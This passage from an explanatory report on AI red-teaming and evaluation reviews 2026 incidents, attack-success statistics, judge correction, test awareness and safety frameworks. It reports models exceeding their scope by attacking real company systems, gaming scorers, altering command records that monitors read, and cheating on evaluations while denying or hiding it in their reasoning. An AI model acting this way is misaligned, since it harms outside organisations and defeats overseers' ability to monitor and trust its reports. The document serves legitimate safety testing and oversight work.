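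A faulty test contributed to this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join in. An agent that never gives up has good reason to look for another way to score when it can't complete a task.

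The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the right answers, but expected the scorer to read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

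A second disagreement matters more to anyone running an agent test. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record of a command differ from what had happened. These were small trials aimed at the scorer, and METR saw no sign that the agents wanted to fool people. Even so, a monitor should not depend only on records that the agent under test can influence.

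METR's account has limits. Its team relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and could not question the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says it marked any removal that was important to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. The public has only OpenAI's explanation of why nobody stopped the run in June.

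### Three misconfigured tests and a live one

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, models reached the real systems of three organisations. The models were playing capture-the-flag in an environment run by Irregular, an outside contractor. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

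In the most damaging case, an invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it realized the company was unrelated to the exercise.

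The connection was open, so no agent had to defeat a barrier. It went unnoticed from April, the month of the earliest incident, until late July because neither company was watching the runs closely enough. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. Irregular told Axios that its investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's transparency (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

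Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It was somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped, but warned that three isolated cases are not an experiment. In a later, more self-critical assessment, it acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends) this severe. It has since added to its tests a deliberately misconfigured exercise that a model can win only by breaking the rules.

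Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one that AISI reported on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on live systems. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so better isolation would not have prevented these actions. When a test needs real internet access, testers have to limit what the agent may do online and monitor it as it works.

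### Isolation, monitoring and the decision to stop

The incidents have changed how both companies isolate their tests. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should not let the code escape. It is also restricting or replacing shared services like the package store, and developing tools that use its own models to attack the test environments regularly. A simpler measure is needed in Anthropic's case: testers should try every possible connection from inside the sandbox before the first run, including on contractors' systems.

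When testers tighten isolation by cutting off a tool or a website, they may make a solvable task impossible and give a persistent agent a reason to look for a way out of the test environment. The agent that left the first note in May did so because it could not reach a file that its task required. Testers need to check that each task can still be completed with the controls in place, and remove any that can't.

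Clear instructions help as well. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if its prompt had said which systems were in scope. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its commercial coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99 per cent. But instructions can't replace a barrier, since Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising that its target was real.

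Monitoring only works if someone acts on the alerts. OpenAI judges in hindsight that its current system, which reads models' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the alarm on June 27 also came in good time, and OpenAI had no rule then that made stopping the default. Under its new procedure, the most serious alerts reach staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

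Pausing is disruptive, which is one reason to settle the rule for when to pause before any warning signs appear. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also paused some training. OpenAI kept many training and testing jobs for its Astra models on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety work first. While safety tests are on hold, a developer learns less about the dangers of its model.

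For the hypothetical biology model in the sample test plan, which browses the web, the developer could put its containment rules on one page before week 1:

1. An engineer tries to reach forbidden addresses from inside the test machine, and the run starts only if every attempt fails.
2. The model may visit a fixed list of websites for the biology tests. For the data-theft tests, it sees only pages that the engineers own and customer records that they have invented.
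3. The prompt names the permitted systems and tells the model to report a task that it can't complete within them.
4. A person on duty receives alerts as they occur, from logs that the model cannot alter.
5. Any contact with an address off the list stops every run, and the person on duty needs nobody's permission to stop them.
6. Someone with no stake in the launch date decides when to restart, after the team has explained how the contact happened and what the model was trying to do.

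The last rule is the easiest to skip under deadline pressure. When OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, it had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

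## Working out what the results show

After the test runs, a developer has logs and a count of failures. The managers who decide on a release want to know how often the model will fail when customers and attackers use it. Estimating that rate from the count takes some arithmetic and several assumptions, some of which the tests can't confirm.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is a simple fraction:

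attack success rate = attacks that succeeded ÷ attacks made

The difficulty is deciding what counts as one attack. In the earlier example of the household-chemicals assistant, 11 of 200 attempts produced the recipe. Suppose that five testers wrote four prompts each and sent every prompt ten times. The 11 successes came from four prompts, written by three of the testers, and only one of those prompts worked on the first try. The same log then gives four different rates:

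| Unit counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 11 of 200 | 5.5% |
| Prompt, first try only | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| Prompt, best of ten tries | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Tester | 3 of 5 | 60% |

All four are correct. The rate for the best of ten tries is more relevant to an attacker who will send the same prompt ten times. The rate per tester is more relevant to a manager who wants to know whether a person with that much skill and time would get the recipe, though five testers are too few for a precise answer. Researchers who study jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse, give the same name to rates based on several of these units. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives one formula for the average over all tries and another that counts a request as broken if any try succeeds.

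Published counts can mix prompts with responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an old model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 per cent of prompts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of those were harmful. The share of harmful responses is therefore unknown, though it matters most to customers because they receive responses.

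### Repeated attempts

If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 98 per cent chance in 392 tries.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues criticise a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. An earlier team had reported that its new method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31 per cent for an established one. But the new method drew 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising, while the established method drew only one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

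They then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests. They tried 49 settings of the controls that make replies more or less random, and drew 49 replies per request at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20 per cent at all but the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose as the replies became more random. They also sent 160 requests from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had scored 88 per cent with about the same number of tries. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of an elaborate attack's success can come from repeated tries.

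The formula can mislead when a model is much more likely to fail on some requests than on others. For example, two models might both have a 1 per cent failure rate when each of 100 requests is tried once. If the first model has a 1 per cent chance of failing each time, whatever the request, then after 100 tries per request it will have failed at least once on about 63 of them. If the second always fails on one request and never on the other 99, it will still have failed on only one request after the same number of tries.

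Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that this affects rankings too. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a rival on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. Their method estimates how the chance of success varies between requests from a small number of tries, n, and uses the result to predict the rate at a larger number, N:

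rate at N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

The researchers estimate the exponent α by fitting a curve to the results, and it is smaller when more of the requests are almost impossible to break. For example, if 40 per cent of requests have worked after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 76 per cent after 1,000. When the researchers used 100 tries to predict the rate at 1,000, they were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fitted curve is valid only for the requests, attack, model and judge that produced it.

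### When nothing fails

If the engineers of the hypothetical biology model that browses the web try 300 independent malicious pages and none extracts private data, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. A higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so the engineers can give 1 per cent as a 95 per cent upper bound. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 ÷ n after n independent tests without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes bounds of this kind as classical and cites work from 1934.

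A bound of 1 per cent can allow many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. At a rate of 1 per cent, a million requests a day similar to those tested would produce 10,000 failures. The true number might be far lower, even zero, but 300 tests can't show that. The estimate should count only requests similar to those tested. If only one in 10,000 of the pages that customers' assistants read is malicious, a million pages a day contain 100 attacks, and the bound allows one failure a day.

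Lowering the bound is expensive. The engineers would need about 30,000 clean tests to get it down to one in 10,000. Kaur calculates how likely a model with a given failure rate is to pass a test without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
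| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. Kaur uses the calculation to argue against critics who think such tests are nearly worthless. If a model passes every AdvBench prompt, the odds that it fails 0.5 per cent of the time rather than 1 per cent rise by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But the odds that it fails once in 2,000 times rather than once in 1,000 rise by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that for rare and catastrophic harms, developers should stop building larger prompt sets and look for other kinds of evidence. The failure rates in these examples are assumptions, since few developers publish real ones, but the contrast between common and rare harms doesn't depend on the exact values.

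Comparing two models takes more tests than putting a bound on one. Kaur estimates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

These figures also assume that the tests are independent, but many prompts are rewordings of one another. If the 300 malicious pages were ten versions each of 30 ideas, and results for versions of the same idea had a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard correction would divide the count by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The 300 pages would then be equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to roughly 1.9 per cent.

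This correction reduces the number of trials far more in expert red teaming. Kaur argues that a tester who sends 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. By that standard, the six biologists in the sample test plan provide six trials, however many messages they send. If all six fail to get dangerous help, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that a seventh such expert would succeed is 39 per cent.

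### Correcting for an imperfect judge

So far the arithmetic has taken each verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" as correct. In large tests the verdict usually comes from another model, which makes mistakes. Say that 2 per cent of 10,000 replies are really harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of harmful replies, and it wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless ones. It catches 180 of the 200 harmful replies and also flags 294 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The total is 474, so the developer reads a failure rate of 4.74 per cent, more than twice the true one, and most of the flagged replies are harmless. In general:

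observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In this example, the formula gives (4.74 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 2 per cent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. To use it, testers need the judge's error rates, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates from replies that people have labelled.

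When failures are rare, the accuracy of the correction depends heavily on that labelled set. If people label 300 harmless replies and the judge wrongly flags nine, the best estimate of its false-positive rate is 3 per cent, but the plausible range is about 1.4 to 5.6 per cent. With a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the formula would give a true failure rate of 3.1 per cent. With 4 per cent it would give 0.9 per cent, and above 4.74 per cent the result would be negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge barely distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones. The formula doesn't help when the judge flags nothing, because the result is then zero or less however many failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that in this case only independent human labels can put a limit on the true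 rate.

Real judges can be much worse than the one in the example. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97 per cent of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. The other three, all general-purpose models, caught 65, 17 and 6 per cent. These were small, free models and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may well do better. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which also used small models, found that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

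A single correction for the judge's errors may not suit every model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80 per cent of each system's replies. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured failure rates are 46 and 60 per cent. The researchers also cite published results in which changing the judge reversed a ranking. With a rule-based judge, the same attack had a success rate of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent.

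An accurate judge doesn't make up for poorly chosen prompts. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The team found only one prompt among the set's ten on political activities where an answer would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two attack success rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate the same kind of quantity. They want testers to define the harm, the attacker's resources and how repeated attempts are combined, and to check the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded separately on each model and each attack. They don't ask this of teams that only want to know whether a failure is possible, since one good example is enough to show that.

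### Forecasting rare failures

A developer that can't run 30,000 tests might still learn from the requests its model refuses. A model that refuses a request 99 times may comply the hundredth time, so even a refused request has a measurable chance of failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these chances to predict failures that had not yet appeared.

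The researchers estimated each request's chance of producing the harmful output, then looked at how the highest chances grow with sample size. The worst request in 1,000 is usually riskier than the worst in 100. They converted each chance p into a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extended it to a much larger one.

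To check the forecasts, the team had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted how likely the most effective request among 10,000 to 90,000 others was to succeed. The tests used Claude models that are now old. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind of error because they falsely reassure the developer. The team also found that the combined risk over many requests could be high even when no single request worked reliably.

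Most of these experiments measured the chance of a specific sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than checking whether whole answers are useful. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. They predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time, and 75 per cent of these predictions were correct. The largest simulated deployments had 500,000 requests, while real ones can have billions a day.

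*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) continues this work. It rewords 309 queries to make 7,725, then uses 30 per cent of them to estimate the risk and the other 70 per cent to stand in for real use. In both studies, the test queries and those standing in for real use come from the same source, but real attackers change their queries when they see what the model refuses.

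### Whether the tests resemble real use

The bounds and forecasts all depend on the assumption that the test requests resemble those the model will receive after release. This is the most important assumption, and a larger sample from the same source does not make it more likely to be true. For example, the plan for the biology model covers only English, so 300 tests without a failure give no upper bound on how often the model would fail in Hindi.

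Kaur compared the wording of two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with that of 9,089 messages from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Most of those users were having ordinary conversations, so the result doesn't show that the tests differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

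The failure rate also has to stay the same after the tests end. It may fall if the developer improves a filter, or jump if one attacker posts a working method online. Thousands of people can then use that method and skip the failed attempts that kept the average low.

### Abilities the testers did not find

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get out of a model and what it can do at its best. To narrow it, AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails for the same reason. Testers still don't know how much of the gap remains.

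Kaur proposes that testers measure their skill with a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a team finds the ability in 90 per cent of its attempts on such models, and reports it by mistake in 10 per cent of its attempts on models that lack it. If the team then tests a new model and finds nothing, the odds that the new model has the ability fall by a factor of nine. If the team reported the ability by mistake in 85 per cent of attempts, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed with them.

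A positive control is less useful if the new model recognises that it is being tested and the reference model does not. The new model might then hide an ability or behave better than it would with customers. Adding more prompts won't help if the model recognises them all as tests. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

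Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, if it misbehaves because it thinks the situation isn't real. But it may be wrong about that, as Claude Mythos 5 was when it uploaded malicious software to a public registry. Testers therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in an artificial setting just because the model thought it was being tested.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour, which included cheating and concealing what it had done, was overt. OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, which suggested to METR that the company would also catch something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

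### Cheating

Models can also produce misleading results by breaking the rules of a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. In AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, all five models examined tried to cheat in some runs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the task or probed the test software for the answer.

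AISI used another model to read the records of each run and find the cheating attempts. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. AISI staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, because they did not consistently admit it. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often no more reliable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning at all for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of cases. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

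METR ran into a more serious version of the problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the test at more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day. On METR's standard set-up, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

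| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of the tasks honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several of the most informative long tasks have no data left |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model gets credit for tasks it did not do as intended |

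The first figure puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. The last implies that Sol can do tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks, which is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its own test. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so another team running the same tasks could get different numbers.

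METR still had to assess the risk, and it judged that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

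## Turning findings into a release decision

Managers can't decide whether to release a model from a red-team finding alone, so developers try to set out beforehand, in a safety framework, how findings will affect release. The framework sets thresholds for severe harms and specifies the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies other elements, including a timetable for testing, oversight from inside and outside the company, and conditions for halting development.

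### From a failed test to a signature

In the earlier example of the hypothetical biology model, two of the six biologists get past the finished product's filter in week 6 by spreading a request over several messages. Each independently judges that the answer removed a serious obstacle for a biology graduate working alone. This meets the failure standard managers agreed on before testing began.

The team assigns the finding to the biological weapons risk category and looks up the threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. This threshold concerns the model's ability, so the results from weeks 1 to 4, when the safeguards were off, matter more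 than the broken filter. Suppose those results are ambiguous. The model removed some obstacles, but that is a long way from producing a weapon. Managers can order more tests or treat the threshold as crossed because they can't rule it out. They choose to treat it as crossed, which is more cautious but may add safeguards the product doesn't need.

The framework then lists the safeguards they need. At this threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers that screen for dangerous content, exemptions only for trusted users, continued red teaming and bug bounties, and security controls. The biology company has a similar list, and the week 6 result shows that one safeguard on it, the filter, is failing because it reads each message separately. Engineers change it to read the whole conversation.

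In weeks 11 and 12 the biologists repeat the successful attack and try new ones, since the filter may recognise only the old one. They also check that students can still get help with coursework. This time all six biologists fail to get dangerous help, but six trials are too few to rule out a substantial risk.

Managers must now judge the residual risk, which is what remains with the safeguards in place. They weigh undiscovered attacks, untested languages and how soon monitoring would catch someone misusing the model against the benefits of release. Because there is so little evidence that the repair works, the sensible choice is to sell the product with advanced laboratory help switched off for everyone except verified institutions. An executive who isn't responsible for the launch date signs the decision. The record includes any objections and the events that would reopen the decision,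 such as a new jailbreak or a retrained model.

### Who sets the thresholds and who can overrule them

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow this outline, with different thresholds and different people in charge.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3, September 2025 |
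| Thresholds | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Critical capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with separate levels for loss of control |
| Effect of crossing one | High requires safeguards before release; Critical requires them during development too | The company's planned protections, and a published analysis of the remaining risk | An internal review of whether the safeguards are adequate |
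| Who decides | Company leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. Two executives could therefore look at the same retest, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties.

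Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, rather than listing the exact tests or controls that each future threshold will require. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument is. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the company's periodic Risk Reports and the plans that depend on them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to keep the company to its public mission. The company needs explicit approval from both bodies only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose.

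Google DeepMind's framework was the only one of 12 to include all four risk areas suggested in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). But the paper gave it 11 per cent for governance and criticised its reliance on discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

### SaferAI's scores

That paper came from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Its researchers scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A criterion that a framework never mentions scores 0 per cent, a moderately detailed commitment scores 50 and an exemplary one scores 100. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative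 wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51. No framework scored above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. All scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk the company will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

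Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only what companies had promised in writing. A careful company with a short document would score badly, and a company might not keep a promise that had earned it points. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A threshold that is far too high can still score well, because the criteria reward having a threshold. The choice of benchmark also affects rankings. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

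Developers have also made a more basic argument against detailed commitments, though not in reply to SaferAI. When Anthropic removed some numerical testing rules from its policy in 2024, including a sixfold safety buffer, it said that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature for confident predictions. Cohere excludes self-replicating AI from its framework because it considers research on the likelihood of that risk methodologically immature. These are fair reasons not to fix a test method years ahead, but they don't explain why a framework would leave unclear who can veto a release. Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between the median (20 per cent) and the best existing practice (75 per cent) in governance.

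### Three decisions in 2026

On August 7, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. By September 1 it had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation.

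OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The Critical level calls for stronger safeguards but does not forbid release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems.

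Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 5.5 depended on which of two weapons thresholds the model had crossed. The company judged that it had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one for novel weapons. A model would cross the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September with the protections that the lower threshold requires.

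The wording of the higher threshold affects this result. Anthropic revised it in May 2026, saying that the new text better reflected the threat. A March 2025 version covered models that could substantially improve the abilities of a moderately resourced state weapons programme, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. A model might do that without replacing a top specialist. No simple test score can establish whether a model meets the threshold under either wording.

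Anthropic can test its filters more directly. It built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties the company had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the system met the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants together, though Anthropic both set that goal and judged the result.

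OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding the model back and described its current review process. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before customers get it. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring to contain a model during research, and more on the model's own good behaviour once it has wider access.

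That may explain why OpenAI released Astra and held back its successor. A developer can restrict a dangerous skill to a few vetted users, but a model that goes beyond its instructions might do so for any customer who gives it tools. OpenAI also wants to examine this kind of risk earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI admits it can't yet match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

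### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still allowed deployment past a threshold only with the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this unconditional commitment.

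Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with similar models can make such arguments, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Both commitments apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so the ability to help design a new pathogen would not trigger either one. They also don't cover the case that worried Anthropic,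 in which a careless competitor is close behind.

Stelling and colleagues, who scored the version before the rewrite, warn that when several companies measure their risk against competitors', standards could weaken across the industry, because each company could point to the others and none would have to act first. OpenAI also said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce the change and keep its own protections stronger. Anthropic's argument has force if a pause by one company would leave the world less safe, but the company making that judgement would also lose money by pausing.

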